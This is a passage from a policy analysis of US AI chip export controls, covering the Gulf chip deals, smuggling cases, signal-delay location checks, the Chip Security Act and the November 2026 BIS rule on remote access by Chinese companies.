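Supporters of the deals argue that if the United States does not supply the Gulf, China will. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, argues that broad export controls gave China influence over AI in the Middle East and that Beijing could use Chinese systems there for surveillance. Microsoft officials told CSIS that American chips and cloud services would "lock" the UAE into American technology because switching later would be costly.

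CSIS was skeptical because G42 already buys from several chip companies and wants its software to run on any of them, and large AI companies have enough engineers to switch if they must. China also can't make enough advanced chips to replace American ones at this scale. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* draws the opposite lesson from that shortage, arguing that the United States could make continued access to chips conditional on Gulf commitments. This is probably the better argument, since a buyer with no good alternative will usually accept an audit.

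Supporters also say that American operators supply the security. That is a fair point about the chips Microsoft runs itself, and about Stargate UAE if OpenAI and Oracle operate it as planned. It does not apply to the chips that G42 and Humain buy for their own use, or to those that the Emirati armed forces may now buy.

Critics in Congress worry most about China. An August 2026 letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Senate Banking Committee, cites reports that American intelligence had intercepted communications about a Chinese plan to steal technology through G42. It also cites a Politico report that government staff had warned of major security risks before the July upgrade. CSIS notes that the UAE's air force trained with China's in Xinjiang in July 2024. A source told Reuters that smugglers had moved AI chips to China through several countries, including the UAE,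 according to KSL's *UAE deepens AI links with US after past curbs over China*.

G42 replies that it has removed the Chinese equipment, given up the investments and built controls that Washington helped design. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary on the July rule "inaccurate" and argued that the upgrade would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Public evidence shows that G42 made costly changes, but there is little evidence on whether a Chinese intelligence service could still recruit someone inside the company.

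Leber and colleagues object that the UAE appears to have made no new security commitments in return for the upgrade. Two House Democrats have asked whether President Trump's financial interests influenced the upgrade (Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's office, *Kamlager-Dove, Meeks Demand Answers from Lutnick on Trump's Financial Interests*, 2026). BIS's stated reasons are the UAE's military cooperation, its investment in the United States and its own export controls, which an American export control officer stationed there helps to monitor.

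Enforcement is the hardest problem for the deals' defenders, because it rests mainly on the threat to withhold future chips. When each order needed a license, officials could check how the buyer had handled its previous chips before approving more. G42 no longer needs that approval and can order as many chips as it can pay for and Nvidia can supply.

The approval for G42 and Core42 expires on April 6, 2027, unless BIS extends it. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that G42 will become a US company with mostly American investors. If it has not done so by that date, it must apply to keep its status. BIS could use that application to require an outside audit, the tracking system G42 has promised, and a published set of security terms.

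## Chip tracking and remote access: the measures of 2026

The Gulf terms applied to a few named companies. In countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, most buyers needed no license for much of 2025 and 2026, so BIS had no chance to set terms. The 2026 measures are narrower and deal with whether an exported chip is still where the seller sent it and who is using it.

### Evidence of smuggling

Nobody has a count of smuggled chips. Grunewald and Fist (2025), in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, estimated that smugglers moved between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is so wide because they had to work from indirect evidence, such as press reports about particular smuggling networks. The estimate is also two years old.

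Court cases give firmer but much smaller numbers. In October 2025 a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner pleaded guilty in a scheme that, according to the Justice Department, exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. If each chip cost about $30,000, that is around 5,300 chips, or 4 percent of the median estimate for 2024.

In a larger case, federal prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, in March 2026. Prosecutors allege that the three arranged the sale of $2.5 billion worth of servers to a company in Southeast Asia, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. Singapore had charged three men with fraud in February 2025, accusing them of lying to server suppliers about who the end users would be.

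The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is less clear. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that American officials suspect it of passing on Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Nvidia said in 2025 that it had looked into Megaspeed and found no reason to believe that chips had been diverted, but Megaspeed is one of its large customers.

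The $12 billion is the reported value of the deals, so it is weak evidence of how many chips were smuggled. If Megaspeed kept the chips in Southeast Asia and rented them to Chinese companies, it did not divert them, and such rentals were generally legal until November 2026.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters in May 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On December 3, 2026, he testified to the Senate that computers containing Nvidia chips are being smuggled. His testimony is strong evidence of smuggling because he had commercial reasons not to give it, but it doesn't narrow the estimates of how many chips are involved. It seems safe to say that smugglers have moved thousands of chips, while the claim of hundreds of thousands is plausible but unproven.

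### How to check where a chip is

The cheapest technical check relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A server at a known address sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures the delay. Light travels through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most

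5 × 200 = 1,000 kilometers from the server.

The chip may be much closer, because busy equipment and indirect cables also cause delay. It can't be farther away unless the signal took a faster route than fiber. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, 300 kilometers per millisecond, the limit would be 1,500 kilometers.

Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away. A reply within 10 milliseconds rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, because a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds over fiber. A slow reply alone doesn't show that the chip has moved, since the network may be congested. Replies to servers in several cities narrow down the chip's location, because it must be within range of all of them.

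The method is less useful close to China. Shenzhen is less than 900 kilometers from Hanoi, so a 10-millisecond reply to a server in Hanoi could come from a chip in either city. The method also depends on the chip's key and software being secure. If a chip stops replying, it may be broken, retired or stolen, and someone has to visit the site to find out.

Audits and company attestations, meaning signed statements by the operator, can cover more than location.

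| Method | Where the chip is | Who uses it | How the building is secured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Within a certain distance, as often as needed | No | No |
| On-site audit | Yes, on the day of the visit | Partly, from contracts and logs | Yes |
| Company attestation | If the company is honest and well informed | Same | Same |

Auditors can match serial numbers to export records and check physical security, but they need the host government's permission to enter the country and can visit only so many sites. They can also be fooled. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that the defendants deceived inspectors. An attestation costs almost nothing and creates legal liability for lying, but that liability matters less to a company that plans to disappear.

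These methods work best together. Software could check 100,000 chips every day, and auditors could use the results to choose which few buildings to visit. But signal delay alone would be a very poor way to enforce a security standard, because a chip replies just as fast from an unguarded warehouse as from a secure data center.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tool

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, sponsored the House version, with Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, among its cosponsors.

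As introduced, the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before export. It would allow mechanisms based on software, firmware, hardware or physical security, as long as they were feasible when the bill became law. Exporters would have to tell BIS promptly if they had credible information that a chip had been moved from its licensed location or tampered with. The department would also have a year to study further mechanisms, which it could require later.

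Congress had not enacted the bill by December 6, 2026, but was considering a chip-tracking mandate in the annual defense bill. On December 3, lawmakers were still seeking President Trump's approval for stricter chip controls in the defense bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026).

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, has called mandatory tracking "potentially infeasible." Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, disagrees. *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (Reuters, 2025) reported his view that the technology was readily available and that much of it was already built into Nvidia's chips. Independent experts interviewed by Reuters agreed. Two people with direct knowledge told Reuters that Google was already tracking the location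 of the AI chips in its data centers.

Nvidia has since weakened the association's case. By December 2025 it had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from signal delay. In 2026 it decided to require Fleet Intelligence, its tool for monitoring chips in customers' data centers, at neoclouds (newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips) based outside the United States. Nvidia also announced expanded export-control programs on November 30, days before Huang's testimony (Dille, 2026, *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs*).

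The association's claim that location checks are infeasible is hard to defend for rough checks, because the largest seller requires its own monitoring tool. The claim is stronger if it means that every chip company would have to build, within 180 days, a check that resists a determined smuggler. Requiring rough checks now, and stronger ones later if they prove workable, would avoid most of that objection, and the bill as introduced comes fairly close to this.

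Nvidia decides which customers its requirement covers and could drop it under commercial pressure. A law could fix both problems. It could also cover other chip companies, such as AMD, and make Nvidia report suspicious results to BIS.

### The gap left by the unenforced rule

In November 2023, BIS began requiring a license to send advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, or with a Chinese parent, even when the destination was a third country. The AI Diffusion Rule moved that requirement into a different section of the regulations as part of its worldwide license requirement. When BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, exporters could not be sure whether the older requirement still applied. A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary might therefore have been able to buy chips without a license.

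BIS answered on May 31, 2026, that the license requirement still applied because it was older than the Diffusion Rule (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*). NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that it is unclear how many chips were shipped during the year of confusion.

BIS let "bona fide operators" of data centers keep using, storing and servicing those chips "until further notice" and did not try to get them back. Baker McKenzie's *BIS clarifies that license requirements for advanced computing items* describes this as relief from General Prohibition 10, the ban on dealing in illegally exported items. But BIS didn't define "bona fide operator," so a data center owner in Johor, Malaysia, could not be sure he qualified.

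GAO found on May 12 that the announcement of non-enforcement was itself a rule and could not formally take effect until BIS submitted it to Congress. Rosenbaum and Levitt thought the finding would matter little in practice, because GAO cannot make BIS enforce anything.

The guidance covered sales to Chinese companies but not rentals, so a Malaysian-owned company could still rent its chips to a laboratory in Beijing.

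### The November 2026 rule

BIS addressed those rentals in the interim rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know the center will provide more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power, equal to about 760 H100s, to companies headquartered in Macau or an arms-embargoed country, including China. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places.

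For example, 1,000 H100s come to about 15.8 million TPP, so a data center in Johor would need a license to rent that many to a Shanghai company, but not to rent it 700 (about 11.1 million TPP). It would still need a license if it split the 1,000 chips between two buildings and they were "linked," which Morrison Foerster explains as networked to share resources and work as a unified whole.

The threshold is low compared with what it takes to train a leading model. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations, the training threshold in the Diffusion Rule. They would be enough to run models for customers or adapt an existing one.

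The rule also applies if the operator takes on the Chinese customer after the chips arrive. Operators that were already serving such customers above the threshold have until February 17, 2027 (90 days) to get a license, or they may face restrictions on future exports. BIS will review applications case by case. It expects chip exporters and data centers to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly.

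BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos on a social media site, because it considers them less dangerous. This exemption could be difficult to police, because customers can use the same chips to recommend videos and to train a language model within a single day, and an operator who respects their privacy may not be able to tell which they are doing.

The second main change is a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the final customer is. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter files reports, which Stan says are due monthly. The exemption applies only to this requirement. An American cloud company in Malaysia can import chips for its own data center without a license, but still needs one if it will serve Chinese customers above the threshold.

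The rule also does not cut Chinese companies off from every American chip. Under the January 2026 policy (Federal Register, 2026), BIS may license some less advanced chips for China itself if shipments there do not exceed half the volume sold to customers in the United States.

Most of this concerns who uses the chips rather than how data centers protect them. A data center in Germany with no guards or alarms can comply if it has no Chinese customers. Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese laboratory would require a license even if the data center met every security condition in the Diffusion Rule. Under the new rule, a Malaysian operator needs a license for its chips, and BIS could attach conditions on guards, staff or audits. But American companies with data centers in Malaysia are exempt from that license, so BIS could not use it to impose the same conditions on them.

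### What survives of the Diffusion Rule

The November rule also formally rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide license requirement and the control on model weights. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule and an exception for chip manufacturing, according to Morrison Foerster.

The rule's effect on the Data Center VEU program, under which BIS approves foreign operators in advance, is less clear. The rule amends Part 748 of the regulations, which contains the program, but BIS does not mention the program in its summary. Gayed (2026), in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, writes that the rule removed the whole Data Center VEU framework, but elsewhere in the article he says only that it removed the caps. The article is an investment newsletter, so it is weak evidence on a point of law.

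BIS created the program in a separate rule in October 2024, so rescinding the Diffusion Rule would not necessarily end it. If the original version survives, it could become useful again in the five countries that now need licenses. The detailed security conditions were probably rescinded with the Diffusion Rule, because they came with its expanded version of the program.

With the weights control gone as well, BIS seems to have no general rule that requires a foreign data center to protect an American company's model weights. It can still require this in individual licenses.

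### Reactions

John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule an "important step" that closes loopholes China had exploited for years, in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). His statement was about keeping chips from Chinese companies and did not mention data center security.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan that he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written. This may matter because BIS must now interpret and enforce a text that other officials drafted.

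Industry lawyers have focused on the rule's details. Morrison Foerster considers some of its claims about the legality of earlier rentals to Chinese companies "contestable." That objection has some merit, because BIS had long advised that its regulations did not cover such rentals, and operators signed contracts relying on that advice. The firm also advises companies to consider commenting on the threshold and on how BIS adds up linked data centers. Comments are open until January 19, 2027.

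Gayed, who was recommending Nvidia's stock, welcomed the rule as deregulation that favors American cloud companies over foreign rivals in five fast-growing markets. He is probably right about the advantage, because a Singaporean cloud company must now wait for a license, while an American competitor in the same city can receive its chips once the paperwork is complete.

Chinese developers appear to take the threat seriously. The Business Times (2026) reports in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, citing unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas data centers. This forecast suggests that remote access has been very valuable to at least one leading Chinese laboratory.

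Host governments also have reason to act, because BIS says that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. Malaysia acted before the rule, and since July 2025 has required a permit to export or transship American AI chips. The permit requirement should help against smuggling, but it doesn't cover Chinese companies that rent chips inside Malaysia.
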